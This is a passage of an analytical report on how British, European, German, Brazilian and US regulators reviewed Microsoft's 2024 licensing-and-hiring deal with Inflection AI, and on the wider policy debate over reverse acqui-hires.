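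Microsoft's internal documents regularly tracked other competitors but rarely mentioned Inflection. The CMA also read documents from another company, probably OpenAI, whose name it redacted. In late 2022 and the first half of 2023, these referred to Inflection a few times as a possible competitor in artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). Later documents tended to stress the differences between the two companies.

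Inflection had invested heavily in Pi's emotional intelligence and considered itself the leader in it, though nobody had an objective way to measure it. Several competitors told the CMA that they were not concentrating on emotional intelligence, or that it was one feature among others such as accuracy, speed and price. Others expected it to become more important, and one called it very important for chatbots, but they said ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.ai had it too.

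Some of this evidence is thin. Almost no competitor gave a view on how good Pi's emotional intelligence was, in some cases because they did not know the product. That is decent evidence that Pi put no pressure on them at the time, since companies don't usually respond to products they have never looked at. It is much weaker evidence about what Pi might have become, and no outside company gave evidence on that. The CMA nevertheless concluded that Inflection lacked strong innovation capabilities compared with its competitors and was unlikely to become a close competitor to Microsoft. Microsoft had argued that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to fund new models. This was a harsh verdict on a company that investors had reportedly valued at $4 billion nine months before the deal, and it may help explain why they accepted a small profit.

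The case on foundation models was even weaker. Inflection planned to offer its models to businesses, which could adapt them for uses such as customer service. The CMA found very few internal documents about the plan from before the deal. It reported the views of only two potential customers, but the product had barely reached the market. One had considered testing Inflection's model but said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities, including personality. The other saw nothing that made Inflection stand out.

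The clearance looks right on the two questions the CMA asked, which were both about the loss of Inflection. But the CMA did not separately assess whether hiring Inflection's team would strengthen Microsoft's position in AI. Two competitors had told the CMA that Inflection's main strengths included its engineers and managers, the people Microsoft hired, and the CMA agreed that the team was talented.

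The decision is harder to check because the redactions cover Inflection's account of its difficulties, including most of what it and others said about Pi's prospects, and most of its business plans. A reader can follow the legal argument and rework the 25% test, but can't tell whether Inflection was in serious trouble before Microsoft arrived. If it was, investors would have had good reason to take their money back, but if it wasn't, the CMA may have underestimated what Inflection could have become.

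### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission (2024) also considered the deal a merger, because it gave Microsoft everything needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and foundation models. The deal was too small for automatic EU review, so the Commission invited member states to refer it, and seven did. They withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 3 September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL, that countries cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves, so the Commission took no decision. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then examined the contracts, including those between Microsoft and Inflection's shareholders. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) calls the deal a de facto takeover, but the authority dropped the case because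 Pi had too few German users. It also found that Microsoft paid more than €400 million, or roughly $435 million at the time, which is consistent with the $650 million in press reports.

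## The American investigation and the rules on reporting acquisitions

Unlike the CMA's inquiry, the American inquiry into the deal began with whether Microsoft should have reported the March 2024 agreements before carrying them out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for reviewing mergers with the Justice Department, enforces this reporting requirement under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976. The HSR Act covers purchases of shares or assets, which are harder to identify in the Inflection deal than the business activities covered by British law.

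### What companies must report

The parties to a large acquisition make a Hart-Scott-Rodino filing with both agencies and wait, usually 30 days, before closing. The wait gives the agencies time to look for harm to competition, as Pilotto explains in *FTC Announces Revised Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2024*. If an agency asks for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply it.

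For 2024 the FTC raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $111.4 million to $119.5 million. The change took effect on 6 March, 13 days before Microsoft announced the hiring, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2024). Deals worth up to $478 million generally needed a filing only if both parties were also large enough, but above that figure their size did not matter. Microsoft reportedly paid $620 million for the licence alone. If Microsoft acquired something the Act covers with that payment, it had to file unless an exemption applied.

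A filing would have delayed the deal. The letter of intent is dated 1 March 2024, so even if the companies had filed that day, they would normally have had to wait until the end of the month.

The penalty for not filing is small for a company of Microsoft's size. JD Supra, a legal news site, gives the 2024 maximum as $51,744 a day. If a violation lasted from 19 March 2024 to 5 December 2026, the maximum at that rate would be about $51 million, or 8% of what Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection.

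### Why the deal may fall outside the rules

Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the Act applies to purchases of voting shares, assets or interests in unincorporated businesses. No public account describes Microsoft buying Inflection shares in March 2024, and the larger line of credit was a loan. Inflection's roughly 70 employees were not assets it could sell, and each could resign and sign a contract with Microsoft.

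FTC staff take the view that granting a non-exclusive patent or trademark licence does not transfer an asset. An exclusive licence can transfer one, but only if it excludes even the company that granted it, according to another published staff interpretation. Microsoft's licence was non-exclusive, so on this view Microsoft acquired no asset through the licence, regardless of what it paid.

Inflection's computing clusters would count as assets if it owned them, but it probably rented them. FTC staff have also said that a sublease isn't an asset, and the same reasoning might well apply if Microsoft only took over a rental contract.

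Each agreement may therefore fall outside the Act, even though together they gave Microsoft most of what it would have wanted from buying the company. Goodwin says it is unsettled whether a non-exclusive licence combined with targeted hiring amounts to an acquisition of assets. The FTC staff's positions are informal, don't bind a court and can change. For years the staff advised that special dividends, which are one-off payouts to shareholders that can shrink a company before its sale, could not be a way of avoiding the filing duty, but they later withdrew that advice.

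Brazil's competition authority required the companies to notify it of the Inflection deal, then cleared the deal without conditions in July 2026. Baumert (2026) reported in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification* that the authority described the arrangement as a new form of asset acquisition. The decision has no force in the United States, but it shows that a regulator can classify such a deal as an asset acquisition.

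### What the FTC would have to prove

The FTC has a second option that doesn't depend on treating an ordinary non-exclusive licence as an asset. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010) requires it to disregard any arrangement used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and to apply the Act to the substance of the deal. The FTC would have to show that Microsoft and Inflection structured the deal to avoid a filing and that the underlying deal was a reportable acquisition.

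Purpose is the harder part. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that, under the FTC's explanation of the rule, it matters whether the parties had other reasons for the structure. Microsoft could repeat the reasons it gave the CMA, such as protection against lawsuits. Speed would be a weaker reason, because the Act requires parties to wait.

The companies had a motive to avoid review. Fortune wrote on the day of the announcement that it was impossible to imagine Microsoft buying Inflection without a regulatory challenge. But this doesn't prove that they structured the deal to avoid one. The best evidence would be internal messages showing that the companies had planned an outright purchase and dropped it because of the regulators. The CMA blacked out the additional motives it found in Microsoft's papers, so outsiders can't tell whether avoiding review was among them.

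On substance, the FTC could argue that Inflection's remaining rights were worth little without the people who knew how to develop the technology. Microsoft's promise of engineering support would help that argument, as it did in Britain. Microsoft could reply that Inflection still exists and sells its models.

The rule is much easier to apply when a buyer ends up owning the business. In 2019, for example, Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle charges that they had structured Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business to avoid a filing. Microsoft never bought Inflection, so the FTC would have a much less certain case.

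### The inquiry into the Inflection deal

The Wall Street Journal revealed the inquiry in early June 2024, about 11 weeks after Microsoft announced the hiring. It reported that the FTC had sent subpoenas to Microsoft and Inflection for about two years of documents. That period would start in mid-2022, soon after Inflection's founding, and would cover the June 2023 funding round and the negotiations with Microsoft.

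According to Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Microsoft’s Deal With AI Firm Inflection, WSJ Says* (2024), the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an unnamed person, that the FTC wanted to know how the companies had negotiated their partnership. Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC* adds that the Journal had also seen records, so its report did not rest on that person alone. The FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to gain control of Inflection without FTC review.

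Microsoft told GeekWire that it took its reporting duties seriously and was "confident that we have complied with those obligations". It said the agreements had let it recruit a team to speed up work on Copilot while Inflection continued as an independent business. Microsoft's statement answers the accusation about filing but doesn't explain why it chose this structure instead of buying Inflection.

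Kiplinger said the FTC could seek a fine or suspend the deal during a full investigation. Suspension might have had some effect in June 2024, but by December 2026 the former Inflection staff had been at Microsoft for more than two and a half years, and it is hard to see what the FTC could still suspend.

No outcome of the FTC's investigation had become public by December 2026. Goodwin found in July 2026 that the American agencies had not brought an enforcement action against any deal of this kind. The FTC can close an investigation without announcing it, so the lack of news doesn't show whether it cleared Microsoft, dropped the case or is still investigating.

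### The broader investigation of Microsoft

The FTC is also investigating Microsoft's wider business, and readers of news reports can mistake the two inquiries for one. It opened the broader investigation in late 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, continued it, according to *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025).

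This investigation concerns monopoly rather than a missing filing. The FTC is asking whether Microsoft illegally dominates large parts of business computing through its cloud software and AI products, including Copilot. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that by February 2026 the FTC had sent at least half a dozen competitors formal demands for information, with questions about Microsoft's licensing practices. Former Inflection staff work on Copilot, which connects this investigation to the Inflection inquiry. But no report says that the FTC has made the Inflection inquiry part of this larger investigation, and progress in one is not evidence of progress in the other.

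### How American policy has moved

On 16 January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure that companies were not using them to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The word "beginning" is odd because the FTC had reportedly sent subpoenas about Inflection 19 months earlier. He may have meant a general review, but the remark hardly suggests that the Inflection inquiry was close to a result.

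*AI Acquihires Under Fire*, by the law firm Mintz, reports that Ferguson said no single rule could settle when a hiring deal becomes an acquisition, and that the FTC might issue guidance but formal rulemaking might not be the best solution. According to Goodwin, he also partly blamed the previous administration's hostility to acquisitions for encouraging companies to find alternatives.

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal, wanted more. In a letter of 4 February 2026 published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they urged the FTC and the Justice Department to "block or reverse" such deals if they broke antitrust law. They presented the Inflection deal as an early example of a growing pattern and complained about three newer ones:

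- Google paid $2.4 billion in July 2025 to license technology from Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, and hired its two founders and research staff.
- Nvidia, one of Inflection's own backers, announced a $20 billion licensing and hiring deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion.
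- Meta hired the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and paid more than $14 billion for 49% of its shares in June 2025. This is a looser match, because Meta bought a stake.

The Justice Department had already opened an inquiry into the Groq deal, which became public only in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reported that the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek fines but was unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. The legal question is nearly the same as in the Inflection case, so the outcome would probably be better evidence of Microsoft's position than any speech has been.

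The agencies can also challenge acquisitions that nobody had to report, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, bans any acquisition that may substantially lessen competition. In September 2026 the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the states' chief legal officers, published an analysis of how Section 7 might apply to reverse acquihires. A summer law clerk wrote it, so it isn't a statement of what the states intend to do.

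The analysis argues that courts already consider more than a company's current market share. In a 1974 case about General Dynamics, the Supreme Court accepted that a coal producer's past output overstated its strength because the company was running short of uncommitted reserves. The analysis applies the same reasoning to argue that a start-up with few customers may be a stronger future competitor than its sales suggest. It also cites a 2023 appeals court ruling that companies can compete in research before they have a product to sell.

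That is a reasonable reading of the cases, but Section 7 also requires an acquisition, and the article doesn't explain why hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence would count as one. Inflection is also a poor test of the theory, because the article describes it as a formidable early entrant, while the CMA was much less optimistic about its prospects.

### Whether the rules should be stricter

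The main argument for stricter review is timing. Agencies that learn of a deal from a press release have to investigate after the team has moved, and they can't order people back to their old jobs. The company left behind may not recover either. According to the senators' letter, Scale AI cut 200 full-time jobs within weeks of its deal with Meta, and it lost its largest customer, Google, because Google now saw it as part of a competitor.

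Opponents can argue that engineers should be free to leave a struggling start-up without waiting for a regulator, and Microsoft made much the same argument to the CMA. This is a strong objection to reviewing job offers, but a weaker one to a filing duty that applies only when the new employer also pays the old one a large sum. Microsoft could have recruited Inflection's staff without paying Inflection anything, at the risk of a lawsuit.

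Start-ups that cannot raise more money also need to be able to sell quickly. Training models is expensive, and investors may put less into new companies if a failing one can't be sold while it still has some value. A long review can destroy that value, because the best people leave while they wait. Inflection had reportedly been looking for new money before the deal, so its backers might have recovered less after months of uncertainty. The British and Brazilian clearances suggest that a filing would have delayed the deal rather than stopped it, though the FTC was less friendly to large technology companies in early 2024 than it is now.

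Fast deals do not always suit shareholders, however. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports that two former Groq stockholders have sued the company's directors in Delaware, alleging that they handed Groq's technology and engineers to Nvidia without a stockholder vote or an effort to get the best price. The waiver in the Inflection deal shielded Microsoft from such claims, but it is not publicly known whether Inflection's investors also gave up claims against Inflection's directors.
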